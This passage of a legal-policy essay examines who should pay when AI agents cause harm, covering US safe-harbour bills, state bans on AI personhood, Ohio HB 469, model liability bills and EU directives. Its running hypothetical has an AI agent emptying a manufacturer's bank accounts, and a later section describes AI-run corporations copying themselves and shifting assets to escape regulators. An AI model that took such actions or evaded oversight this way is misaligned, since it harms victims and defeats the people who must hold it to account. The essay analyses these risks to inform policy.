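A flat levy would not encourage care, because a careless deployer would pay the same as a careful one. Regulators could charge riskier deployers more, but they would need the information about care that insurers lack. A shared defect could also exhaust the fund. If the ten deployers in the example each paid $2 million a year, they would cover the expected loss, but the fund would need 50 years to collect $1 billion. If the defect appeared in the first year, the fund would have $20 million, and taxpayers or victims would bear most of the loss.

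### Liability across the group and for the developer

Making entities under common control liable for one another's accidents would undo the split without requiring anyone to hold more capital. An accident at any of the ten entities would again put the owner's full $60 million at risk, so the owner would resume paying for precautions. This rule would not help if ten unrelated deployers owned the entities.

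Owners would look for ways around the definition of control. Hansmann and Kraakman warn that if a rule made parents liable only for wholly owned subsidiaries, a parent could escape it by selling 5 percent of the shares. A test based on who actually directs the business would be harder to avoid but also harder to apply. For AI entities, courts could ask who can change the agent's instructions or shut it down.

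Developer liability is better suited to shared defects because the developer can correct the model once for everyone. Suppose a $5 million testing programme would cut the chance of the $1 billion failure from 2 percent to 1 percent. It would reduce the ten deployers' combined expected liability by only $600,000, so they would not pay for it even if they cooperated. A developer that owed the whole loss, and could pay it, would run the tests because they would reduce its expected liability by $10 million.

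The manufacturer would still have to prove that the model was defective and that the defect, not the deployer's instructions, caused the theft. If the developer had to pay for everything, deployers might also become careless with the agent's tools and accounts, which they control. A legislature could reduce that danger by making deployers pay first, up to the limit of their assets, and making the developer pay the rest when a defect in its model caused the loss.

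The history of hazardous waste disposal suggests that such remedies can work together. Hansmann and Kraakman describe how the American industry in the 1970s consisted of many small firms with hardly any capital. A 1976 law required these firms to hold minimum assets or insurance, and a 1980 law extended liability to "owners and operators", a term courts sometimes interpreted to include parent companies, customers and lenders. The industry came to consist of fewer, larger firms with substantial capital, though some companies still used subsidiaries to avoid liability. Similar rules for AI might also favour the largest developers, who can most easily afford them.

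### Harms larger than any developer

Even full liability could fail, because a developer, like an AI entity, is judgment-proof if its system causes more harm than it can pay for. Suppose a developer with $50 billion releases a model that might cause a $1 trillion disaster. A precaution that lowered the chance by one in a thousand would be worth $1 billion to society but only $50 million to the developer, so the developer would not spend $100 million on it.

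This is a good objection to relying on liability alone, but it does not support shielding the developer. Hansmann and Kraakman concede that unlimited liability only moves the limit to the point where the owner goes bankrupt, but argue that it still improves incentives as long as the owner has anything more to lose. If the developer could move the same activity into an entity with $6 million, the precaution would save the developer only $6,000.

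For the largest harms, a legislature could require precautions directly. Shavell notes that safety regulation works even on parties who could never pay for an accident, if they must comply before they start. Its value depends on whether regulators know which precautions to require. Regulation also does not charge a firm for the harm it causes despite complying, so a developer might still release a model whose remaining risks outweigh its benefits.

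## Bills that give developers immunity directly

A legislature can protect developers by abolishing some of the claims against them, without creating an electronic person or an AI-run company. Most proposals of this kind are conditional safe harbours. If the developer publishes certain documents or passes a private inspection, some people harmed by its model can no longer sue it for carelessness.

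When an AIC robs the manufacturer, the manufacturer has a claim to the company's $3 million. A safe harbour gives the manufacturer no one to sue in the developer's place. If the developer qualifies, the manufacturer can sue only the deployer, and if the deployer was careful or has no money, the manufacturer bears the loss. A developer who relies on the safe harbour does not have to blame the AI, so California's ban on the autonomy defence would not affect that developer.

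These bills usually deny immunity to a developer that caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness means knowing about a serious risk and going ahead anyway. The bills therefore mainly block claims against developers that were careless but not reckless, along with strict liability claims. For example, a developer looks reckless if it releases a model without a fix after tests show that the model often breaks into networks. A developer that never ran the tests may only have been negligent, so it could keep its immunity unless testing was a condition of it.

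### The RISE Act and the licensed professional

US Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, in June 2025. It would protect developers from liability when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their AI product to serve a client. The professional must have a licence, owe clients a duty of care and exercise independent judgment when using the product.

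Suppose a radiologist uses an AI product that overlooks a tumour. Today the patient could sue both the radiologist and the developer. Under the bill, a developer that met the conditions would be immune, while the radiologist would remain liable for malpractice. The patient could then recover damages only by proving that a competent radiologist would have caught the mistake.

To qualify, the developer must publish a model card and a model specification before deploying the product. The model card covers topics such as the sources of the training data, the test results and the product's limitations. The model specification contains the instructions that shape the product's behaviour, including the hidden prompt it receives before a user's question and any "constitution" used in training. The developer may black out only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing.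 It must also tell professionals about the product's known limitations and failure modes.

These duties are fairly demanding, but they have gaps. The model card only has to be as rigorous as those of "industry peers", so the requirement would weaken if the whole industry published less. The developer also has 30 days to update its documents after discovering a new and material failure mode. If it learned on 1 March that its product missed a certain kind of tumour, it could still be immune from liability if the product missed such a tumour on 20 March, unless its silence was reckless. Even after the deadline, it would lose its immunity only if the missing update caused the harm.

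Under the bill, a false or misleading output is generally an "error" only if a reasonable developer could have foreseen that it would cause harm. The immunity therefore applies to foreseeable mistakes, which are the ones where a negligence suit might succeed.

The bill gives no immunity for recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud, knowing misrepresentation or any use outside professional services. It would not normally protect the developer in the $100 million case, because the deployer was not a licensed professional serving a client. If a licensed investment adviser had run the agent for a client, the developer could try to claim immunity, since the bill does not require the injured person to be the client. The manufacturer would answer that a theft is not an "error", and that an adviser who lets an agent trade alone is not exercising independent judgment.

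The bill has not advanced. AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025) lists no co-sponsors and no action since the bill was introduced, and PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) shows it still in the Senate Commerce Committee. It was to take effect on 1 December 2025, a year ago, and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

### Illinois SB 3444 and the billion-dollar threshold

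Illinois bill SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), concerns much larger harms. Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, filed it in February 2026. It would cover developers of "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 computational operations or more than $100 million of computing. Developers of models below both thresholds would get no immunity, even if their models caused the same disaster.

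The immunity applies to "critical harm", which means the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage to property rights. The model must have caused or materially enabled the harm in one of two ways. It may have helped somebody make or use a nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological weapon, or it may have acted "with no meaningful human intervention" in a way that would be a crime if a human did it.

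The bill therefore covers a model that acts without human direction. An agent that empties bank accounts because somebody told it to make money fits the second category well. The bill would also protect developers more than the autonomy defence does. That defence usually fails if the agent's conduct was foreseeable, but SB 3444 would protect a developer that could have foreseen the crime and easily prevented it, as long as the developer was not reckless.

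The $100 million theft is too small to qualify, so the manufacturer could still sue. A developer whose carelessness led to a $999 million theft could owe all of it, but if the agent took another $1 million, the developer could owe nothing. In an earlier example, one defect made ten copies of a model steal $100 million each. The bill does not specify whether a court should add such losses together. The developer might argue that it should, because a higher total could give it immunity, while the victims argued against it.

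The developer must publish and follow a safety and security protocol before releasing the model, then publish a transparency report with the release. The protocol must summarise how the developer tests for critical harms, what level of risk would make it act, what safeguards it uses and how it protects the model's weights from theft. If the developer deploys the model itself, the protocol must also explain how it will monitor for critical harm. But the developer only has to have followed the protocol "prior to the release", so a developer that later stopped monitoring would apparently keep its immunity unless stopping was reckless.

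The bill does not require an outside audit or set a minimum standard of safety. It also gives developers a reason to promise little, because they lose their immunity if they break their own protocol, and even a weak protocol qualifies. A developer needs neither document if it does not reasonably foresee any material difference in capabilities or risks between a new model and one it has already evaluated in a similar way.

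A developer with a similar protocol can also be "deemed" to comply if it agrees to be bound by safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the European Union's AI Act, or signs an agreement that lets a US federal agency evaluate its models and release information about the results. The agreement does not require a model to do well in the evaluation. Complying with another state's substantially similar framework would also count.

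*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes two law professors who object to this exchange. Anat Lior of Drexel University notes that the law typically disregards the defendant's state of mind for highly dangerous activities, so protecting everyone who did not act intentionally or recklessly sets the bar "very low". Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked on state bills to increase developers' liability, calls the approach "pretty indefensible".

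### OpenAI, Anthropic and the Illinois poll

OpenAI supported SB 3444 in April 2026. According to PPC Land (2026), Caitlin Niedermeyer of the company's Global Affairs team testified that a "patchwork" of inconsistent state requirements could create friction without meaningfully improving safety. She thought state laws could work if they led towards harmony with a federal system. A spokesperson said the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. These are reasons for common safety rules, but they don't justify immunity for a developer that follows the rules and is careless in some other way.

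Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its relations with US state and local governments, told Fortune that transparency legislation should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That overstates the bill's reach, since it would not have shielded developers from liability for smaller harms or reckless conduct. Anthropic supported another Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would have required public safety plans and, as Munis reports, made developers liable for certain harms to children.

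Opponents also cited a poll by the Secure AI Project, which campaigns for AI safety laws. Its policy director, Scott Wisor, told Wired that it had asked people in Illinois "whether they think AI companies should be exempt from liability" and 90 percent opposed the idea (quoted in Capitol Fax, *It’s just a bill*, 2026). As Wisor described it, the question did not mention the publication duties, the $1 billion threshold or the exception for recklessness. The poll is good evidence that a general exemption would be unpopular, but it does not show how people would judge an exemption with these conditions.

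PPC Land reports that even Cunningham told Politico the final bill was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief. After three extended deadlines, the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless the legislature passes it before the current term ends.

### What Illinois enacted instead

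On 6 July 2026 Governor J.B. Pritzker signed a different bill, SB 315, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026)). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a safety framework and, from 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year.

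The law gives developers no immunity. Section 30 preserves all "rights or remedies under existing law", so the manufacturer could bring the same negligence suit as before. The law also creates no new claim for victims. Under section 25, only the attorney general can seek penalties, which go to a state fund and cannot exceed $1 million for a first violation or $3 million for a later one. Those sums are tiny compared with a $1 billion disaster, so most of the financial pressure on developers would still come from ordinary tort suits.

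The law could help those suits indirectly. If an audit found that a developer had skipped tests it promised in its framework, the manufacturer would presumably use the report as evidence of carelessness. A developer with a clean audit would use it to show that it had taken care.

OpenAI and Anthropic both backed SB 315, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026). OpenAI's support shows it was willing to accept disclosure duties and audits without immunity, even if it would have preferred immunity.

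### Private certification in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 813* (2025), as rewritten by Senator Jerry McNerney in March 2025, would have the state's attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. If a certified system then injured someone or damaged property, its certification would be an affirmative defence, meaning that a defendant who proved it would win even if the plaintiff's allegations were true. The defence would not apply to claims of intentional misconduct.

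The strongest criticism came from legislative staff, in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). The defence also covered companies that deploy AI. In the committee's example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts its cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not recover damages from either the developer or the company. Deployers would also have a reason not to look for dangers, since what they found might help to prove intentional misconduct. This version was more generous to defendants than SB 3444, because it also protected reckless ones and required no minimum level of harm.

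Certifiers might also lower their standards to compete for customers, and each would audit its own independence from the industry. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed the bill despite its offer of immunity, complaining of vague criteria and too little industry involvement. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* also urged caution about deciding too early who should certify a company's good faith.

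After the committee's objections, McNerney agreed in April 2025 to replace the defence with a presumption that the developer of a certified system had taken due care, which a plaintiff could rebut with evidence to the contrary. This presumption helps developers much less than it appears to, because a plaintiff in a negligence suit already has to prove carelessness. Deployers lost all their protection.

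In January 2026 McNerney renamed the private bodies "independent verification organizations" and gave the job of designating them to a new state commission instead of the attorney general. The final version, which became law on 9 September 2026, kept the independent auditors but dropped the commission, and it gives no immunity and no presumption. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the text, a state agency must set criteria by 2028 for approving independent auditors. Hiring one is voluntary, and an audit that follows an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a suit over AI harm. The law takes effect on 1 January, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

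That result is close to what the bill's opponents wanted. The Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent injured people, had argued that courts could already treat compliance with good standards as evidence of care, without making a certificate conclusive.

### What immunity would add

One argument for a safe harbour is that developers do not know what the law requires of them. Engineers disagree about how much testing a frontier model needs, and a jury that has just heard about a disaster may see any skipped test as carelessness. The RISE Act's findings say that unclear liability has slowed the use of AI in professional services.

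It is unclear what careful training or testing involves. The RISE Act and SB 3444 would leave that question unsettled and make it irrelevant for developers that publish the right documents. California's final law addresses the uncertainty more directly, because developers and juries could consult published audit standards.

A better argument for the RISE Act is that a professional can often prevent harm more easily than the developer can. A radiologist can examine the patient's scan and order another one, whereas the developer will never see the patient. This supports holding careless radiologists liable, but not excusing a developer whose product makes mistakes that no radiologist could detect.

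Supporters also present immunity as a reward for disclosure. This argument has become weaker since Illinois required frontier developers to publish safety frameworks without offering immunity in return. It is stronger for the RISE Act, whose model specification would reveal much more about how a product works. But Congress could require that disclosure without barring injured patients' claims.

The main objection is that developers would complete paperwork instead of taking care. A developer liable for the whole of a $1 billion failure would pay for the $5 million testing programme in the earlier example. If SB 3444 protected the developer, the tests would save it nothing in damages. It might still run them to protect its reputation or because its protocol had promised them, but it could have written a protocol without that promise.

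The exception for recklessness keeps some pressure on developers, but mostly over dangers they already know about. SB 3444 at least requires developers to describe how they test for foreseeable critical harms, so a developer could not easily avoid testing altogether, but it could choose tests that were unlikely to reveal expensive problems.

### Uneven state law and federal pre-emption

OpenAI's complaint about inconsistent state requirements has some merit for tort law, since a developer that sells one model nationwide can face different liability rules in each state. A state safe harbour would not fix this. SB 3444 could change Illinois law, but people harmed by the same disaster in Ohio or Texas could ask courts there to apply those states' laws. The immunity would also end if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements, even if those gave developers no immunity.

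Only Congress could give developers uniform protection, by pre-empting (overriding) state law. Section 4(d) of the RISE Act would do so expressly, extending the Act's immunity to claims under state law, where almost all malpractice and negligence claims arise.

Other federal proposals are less clear about lawsuits. In March 2026 the Trump administration urged Congress to pre-empt state AI laws, in a framework that PPC Land describes as a set of recommendations. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft called the Great American AI Act. The Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) describes it as blocking states from enforcing any law related to the development of an AI model. The group campaigns against the draft, and its description does not make clear whether an injured person could still sue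 for negligence.

Whether a federal law overriding state AI rules would also block tort claims would depend on its wording. In 2002 the US Supreme Court held that a federal statute overriding any state "law or regulation" on boat safety did not prevent a negligence suit over a missing propeller guard. In 2008 it held that a federal statute overriding state "requirements" for medical devices did block claims over an approved catheter. A pre-emption clause for AI could therefore give developers partial immunity without mentioning lawsuits. Congress could remove the uncertainty by stating whether tort claims survive.

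### Older immunities and where the money comes from

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, is probably the best-known American immunity for technology companies. It prevents people from suing a website as the publisher of what somebody else posted. It contains no fund for victims, but they can sue the person who wrote the post, if they can find that person. SB 3444 would often leave victims with less. If terrorists used a model to make a weapon, the victims could in theory sue the terrorists. If a model acted alone, they would have no equivalent of the author, only a deployer that may have been careful or may be unable to pay. (Whether Section 230 itself protects AI companies is doubtful, because a chatbot composes its answers and does not merely display what others wrote.)

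The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what the nuclear industry owes after an accident, but it also requires the industry to provide money for victims. Each reactor's owner must carry private insurance, now about $500 million per site. If that runs out, the owners of all the country's large reactors must contribute, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. After a serious accident, victims generally do not have to prove carelessness. According to PPC Land, insurance pools paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

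A similar scheme for AI could pay the victims of a $1 billion failure in full. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI suggested compulsory insurance as a decent first step, partly because insurers would have to work out the risks. But insurers are currently retreating from AI risk. In comments to Politico, Weil warned against copying only the financial part of the nuclear system. Scientists understand fairly well which rules prevent nuclear accidents, and regulators enforce those rules. If the government covered the largest AI losses without comparable regulation, Weil said, it would be "like giving up on policy for mitigating those risks".

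Congress also protected vaccine makers in 1986, when lawsuits were driving companies out of the market. People who believe a covered vaccine injured them must first file a claim with a federal programme, which does not require proof of carelessness and is funded by a tax on each dose. They can reject the result and sue, but the Supreme Court held in 2011 that they cannot sue over a vaccine's design. The programme has paid out more than $5 billion. An AI fund would be harder to run, because medical researchers can list a vaccine's known side effects, while an AI agent could cause harms as different as a bank theft and a misread scan.

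The nuclear and vaccine schemes thus pay victims from another source, and regulators must license a reactor or a vaccine before anyone uses it. The RISE Act and SB 3444 have neither feature. Under the RISE Act, a patient could still sue the professional, who often carries malpractice insurance. SB 3444 would stop victims from suing the developer, usually the richest defendant, for carelessness that leads to the disasters where a deployer is least likely to be able to pay.

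## Laws that close the route, and the case against them

Four US states have passed laws that prevent AI systems from being legal persons. Courts in those states could not hold the agent in the $100 million case responsible for its own debts, but the laws do not specify who should pay instead. Other proposals identify the firm that would be liable for the agent.

### The four bans

Idaho enacted the first ban on legal personhood for AI in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. AI Frontiers describes AI as almost an afterthought in the early bills, whose supporters were mainly reacting against environmentalism and animal rights. North Dakota's ban became law in April 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023). In 2024, Utah barred government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*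 notes that Utah's law also denies personhood to plants, weather and atmospheric gases.

Tennessee's ban is the newest. According to LegiList's *SB 837*, the state's Senate reduced a longer bill on 6 April 2026 to a clarification that "person" in the Tennessee code does not include AI, an algorithm, software, computer hardware or any type of machine. The bill became law on 28 April, according to FastDemocracy, a site that tracks legislation.

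None of the four laws makes an owner or developer liable for anything. AI systems already lacked legal personhood, so AI Frontiers expects the laws to do little immediately beyond stopping judges from recognising such personhood on their own. The robbed manufacturer would have the same claims against the developer and the deployer as before and need the same proof.

By September 2026, legislators in eight other states had considered similar bills. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed one in March by 94 votes to 2, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). In Kentucky, Representative Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat, proposed a law that would also stop people using AI to avoid criminal liability, as James (2026) reported in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*. That provision would matter in a prosecution, but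 it would not help the manufacturer recover its money.

### Ohio's House Bill 469

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* combines a ban with rules about who pays. Its sponsor, Republican representative Thaddeus Claggett, told News From The States that courts must be able to say "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind".

Sections 1357.02 to 1357.05 of the bill declare AI systems nonsentient, deny them legal personhood, and forbid them to marry, own property or serve as an officer, director or manager of any legal entity. Assets associated with an AI system belong to whoever is responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation". The bill does not specify who owns them if three different firms developed, deployed and operated the system.

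Section 1357.06(A), the main liability rule, makes "the owner or user who directed or employed the AI" responsible for any harm the system causes, directly or indirectly. Strohacker (2025), in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, written for the legislature's research staff, takes this to mean that users are liable. Read literally, the section imposes strict liability, so a deployer with the best available monitor would still owe the manufacturer the full $100 million. Under California's ban on the autonomy defence, the manufacturer would have to prove carelessness. But a court might hesitate to read the Section 1357.06(A) rule literally, because section 1357.07 adds that poor supervision "may constitute negligence", which would add little if owners were already liable without fault.

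The bill is more lenient toward developers. Under section 1357.06(B), a developer may be liable if a defect in the system caused the harm, but a user's misuse does not make the developer liable without proof of negligence or a design defect. The manufacturer would struggle with the defect claim, because Ohio's existing product liability statute does not count purely economic loss as harm. It could argue that the developer is an "owner", since the bill's definition includes anyone who "creates" an AI system, but a court would more likely apply the clause written for developers. If the deployer had only $5 million, the manufacturer would have to prove the developer's negligence to recover the other $95 million.

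Section 1357.08 voids any attempt to hold an AI system liable, which should also keep a jury from assigning the system a share of the fault. Under section 1357.10, calling a system "aligned" or "ethically trained" does not by itself reduce anyone's liability. Sections 1357.09 and 1357.12 require firms to prioritize safety mechanisms and report serious incidents promptly. Strohacker points out that the bill defines "emergent properties" as behaviour that nobody programmed or anticipated, but never uses the term.

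Section 1357.11 is about veil piercing. It begins by protecting parent companies and "key stakeholders", who owe nothing under that doctrine unless the claimant proves one of three things:

- somebody intentionally gave a subsidiary too little capital in order to evade paying damages;
- somebody used a corporate structure to misrepresent, obscure or deflect liability for harm by AI;
- the parent directly controlled the development, deployment or risk decisions while trying to shield itself behind layers of companies.

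Although the section is worded as a protection, its grounds are probably easier to prove than the usual ones. Since 2008, Ohio courts have generally required fraud, an illegal act or something similarly unlawful before they pierce the corporate veil. "Deflect liability", by contrast, could describe the ordinary purpose of a subsidiary. A developer that put $3 million into a subsidiary but itself decided how the agent would run would face some risk of liability under the third ground.

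Claggett introduced the bill on 23 September 2025, and it has not left its first committee. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page lists three hearings. At the last, on 13 November 2025, the business group TechNet testified against the bill. A year later, Trau (2026), in *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*, reported that the state was unlikely to pass any AI rules before its December deadline. The bill will lapse when the legislative session ends on 31 December.

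### Whether a ban would stop an AI-run company

A ban on AI personhood does not apply to an AI-run company, because the legal person is the company, not the software. Markovic (2026) concludes in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* that the state bans therefore offer little protection.

Tennessee's wording might unintentionally prevent a company formed there from naming an AI as its manager, because it excludes software from the definition of "person", and LLC statutes commonly define a manager as a "person" who runs the company. Ohio's bill would expressly forbid the appointment. Under either, a company could still appoint a human manager who approves whatever the software recommends.

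Under the uniform statute on which many states base their LLC law, a state cannot refuse to register a company formed elsewhere, such as in Delaware, merely because the company's home state has different rules. But Ohio's section 1357.04 covers "any corporation, partnership, or other legal entity" and is not limited to Ohio companies, so an Ohio judge could treat the appointment of an AIC's manager as void. Delaware's lawyers would answer that the state where a company was formed decides who may manage it.

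Even if the appointment were void, the company would still exist and the dispute over its owner's liability would continue. Section 1357.11(B) would bar firms from using liability exemptions under Ohio law to evade responsibility for direct harm by AI, but it appears not to cover an AIC's member, whose exemption would come from Delaware law. The manufacturer would have a better argument under section 1357.06, because the member can change the AI agent's training and abilities, and the Ohio bill treats anyone who "exercises authority over" an AI system as an owner.

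Refusing to register AICs would not have prevented the theft either, because an agent can break into an Ohio company's bank account without a licence to do business in Ohio. A state could instead protect its residents by making whoever controls an AI-run company liable for harm the company does there, wherever it was formed. An owner could still challenge that rule by arguing that Delaware law governs their liability.

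### Making the developer the manufacturer

The Future of Life Institute offers state legislators a model bill that bans AI personhood and specifies which firm is responsible for a model. It covers general-purpose models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations that could cause death, serious injury or disruption of critical infrastructure if left uncontrolled. The bill would treat such a model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer, unless someone else had altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. To decide whether a model was defective, courts would consider its human control mechanisms, its safety and security protocols, and how rigorously the developer tested it before release.

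Developers, distributors and deployers could be jointly and severally liable, so a claimant could collect full damages from any of them. The firms would then divide the damages according to how much each contributed to the harm. A contract that pushed the developer's share onto a smaller firm would be void.

Suppose a court finds the model in the $100 million case defective and attributes 30 percent of the harm to the developer and 70 percent to the deployer, which has $5 million. Under joint liability, the manufacturer can collect all $100 million from the developer. The developer can claim $70 million back from the deployer but will get only $5 million, so it pays $95 million. If each firm owed only its own share, the developer would pay $30 million, the deployer would pay $5 million and the manufacturer would bear the other $65 million. Joint liability makes the developer bear the risk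 that its customers cannot pay, which gives it a reason to choose them carefully.

The bill would work the same way if the developer owned an AIC, because liability would depend on who made the model, not on how the developer had arranged its companies. But the bill builds on each state's existing product liability law, which generally excludes purely financial loss. The manufacturer might therefore lose its case because the agent stole money, even though it might have won if the agent had wrecked its machine tools.

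Congress has considered the same approach. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products nationwide and let injured people sue developers in federal court. Congress has not passed it, and it will lapse in January 2027 along with the RISE Act.

Senator Marsha Blackburn released a discussion draft on 18 March 2026 that would help the manufacturer more. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), it would allow claims for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty, including claims for financial harm. If a design was "manifestly unreasonable", the claimant would not have to show that a better one existed. Deployers that substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it would be liable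 as developers, and contract terms that unreasonably limited liability would be unenforceable. The nearly 300-page draft also covers copyright, children's safety and data centres' electricity costs, so disagreement over any of those could stop the liability rules too.

Schneier proposes a much shorter federal rule that would make any firm that develops or deploys an AI system responsible for the system's output, unless a person has adopted that output as their own. This would settle whether the AI system itself can be held liable. Congress would still have to decide how developers and deployers should divide liability, and whether a firm that took care should be liable.

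### What Europe has adopted and abandoned

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that firms place on the market after 9 December 2026. It holds the maker of defective software liable without proof of carelessness, and it treats a firm that substantially modifies a product as a manufacturer. A claimant who faces excessive technical difficulty in proving a defect or a causal link can ask the court to presume it after showing that it is likely. The maker cannot exclude its liability to the injured person by contract.

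The manufacturer in the $100 million case would get nothing from the directive. Only humans can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of data they do not use for work. A maker can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may remove that defence. The defence resembles the argument that nobody could have foreseen what an AI would do, but it is harder to use because it depends on what science could have revealed, not on what a careful company would have noticed.

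The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission withdrew in 2025, could have helped the manufacturer. It covered fault-based claims, which businesses can also bring, and would have let courts order firms to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved a relevant fault, courts could in some cases have presumed that the fault caused the AI's harmful output. Without the directive, a robbed European company has to rely on its own country's negligence law.

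### Strict liability for catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a second model bill, which covers much larger losses. It would make frontier developers strictly liable if their models killed at least 100 people, seriously injured 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or caused $1 billion in property damage. Illinois bill SB 3444 would have used two similar thresholds to protect developers from negligence suits.

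The model bill adds up harm over any 12 months, while SB 3444 has no provision on this. If copies of one model stole $100 million from each of ten companies within a year, the total would reach $1 billion, but the victims would have to persuade a court that stolen money is property damage. The single theft in the $100 million case would be too small to qualify.

The institute argues that victims should not have to prove fault, because the evidence about a model's design and training is inside the developer's laboratory, where they cannot see it. It also compares frontier AI with blasting and toxic chemicals, which are dangerous even when handled carefully. Critics could answer the first point with a narrower remedy, such as a duty to disclose evidence. The second point is harder to answer that way, because if a developer takes every reasonable precaution and its model still disables a power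 grid, full disclosure will only show that the developer was careful.

Deployers and end users would be exempt from this strict liability. Existing negligence law would still apply to them, so a deployer that ignored warnings about its agent could have to pay damages.

### Small and open developers

Strict liability might burden small firms more than large ones, because a large firm can spread an occasional loss over many customers, while the same loss could bankrupt a small one. The two model bills address this with the threshold of 10^26 operations, and according to their summaries, startups and university researchers would not be liable. But legislators would have to revise the threshold as computing becomes cheaper and more firms can afford a training run of that size.

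Ohio's bill sets no threshold and defines AI as any software that can simulate "humanlike cognitive functions" and produce outputs from data, even by following fixed rules. It also makes users responsible for indirect harm, so the elderly blogger in Pearson's example, who unknowingly repeated an AI's false accusation, could be liable without having been careless.

Developers that publish their models' weights have a stronger complaint. Under the institute's strict liability bill, they would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any later use or modified version of their models, for five years after release. Suppose a developer publishes weights in 2027, and in 2030 a stranger removes the safeguards and uses the model to attack a power grid. The developer could not have monitored the stranger or switched the model off, but it would struggle to argue that the attack was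 unforeseeable, because people routinely remove the safeguards from published models. Because insurers are cutting back their coverage of AI risk, some developers would probably stop publishing their most capable models, and researchers and small firms that depend on them would lose access.

The institute's supporters can reply that a developer who can't recall its model has more reason to test it before release, and that the victims of the attack had no control over the model. Whether these points justify the rule depends on how much good open models do and how often they would contribute to a catastrophe. Nobody has reliable figures for how often that would happen.

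Europe chose a lighter rule, a directive that exempts free and open-source software unless someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. When a small company supplies software as a component of another firm's product, the two may agree that the manufacturer will not recover its losses from the supplier. An injured person can still sue either company.

### Machine corporations that copy themselves

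*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) argues against every kind of AI personhood and gives particular attention to companies run entirely by software, which it calls machine corporations, or M-corps. Erik Hoel is a neuroscientist and writer, and Anthony Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute.

Their first concern is punishment. Markovic explains that nobody can imprison an M-corp, so it can break a rule whenever the expected profit exceeds the expected fine. Suppose an illegal scheme would earn $10 million and carry a 20 percent chance of a $30 million fine. The expected fine is $6 million, so the scheme is worth more than it is likely to cost. Managers of a human-run company would face the same expected fine plus a 20 percent chance of prosecution, and many would refuse. If the M-corp had already paid out its profits and owned only $3 million, it could pay no more than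 that, and its expected fine would be $600,000.

The argument is weaker against an AIC, which must have a known owner. People working for the owner could still go to prison if they ordered a crime. If they ordered nothing, as in the $100 million case, they probably wouldn't have gone to prison under an ordinary company either.

Copying is the more distinctive problem. Hoel and Aguirre imagine thousands of M-corps registered in the Marshall Islands and doing business in the United States or Europe. When a regulator pursues one of them, the group files court challenges, moves that company's assets to sister companies and forms new M-corps. Delaware's sandbox would not allow this, because a committee has to approve every company, but another jurisdiction might allow it.

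*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) offers a possible answer. It argues that governments create corporations and can dissolve them at their discretion, so dissolving an AI-run corporation avoids the difficulties of switching off a being with rights of its own. But that power belongs to the government that created the company, so Ohio cannot dissolve a company formed in the Marshall Islands. Dissolving a company also does little good if its money has already moved to another.

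In *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, Hoel (2026) adds that an AI running a company would inherit the company's rights, including the right to spend money on elections. Under Delaware's draft, the company would hold those rights, and its human or corporate owner could replace the agent at any time. But an agent that decides how to spend the money would have much of the practical power, at least until the owner objected.

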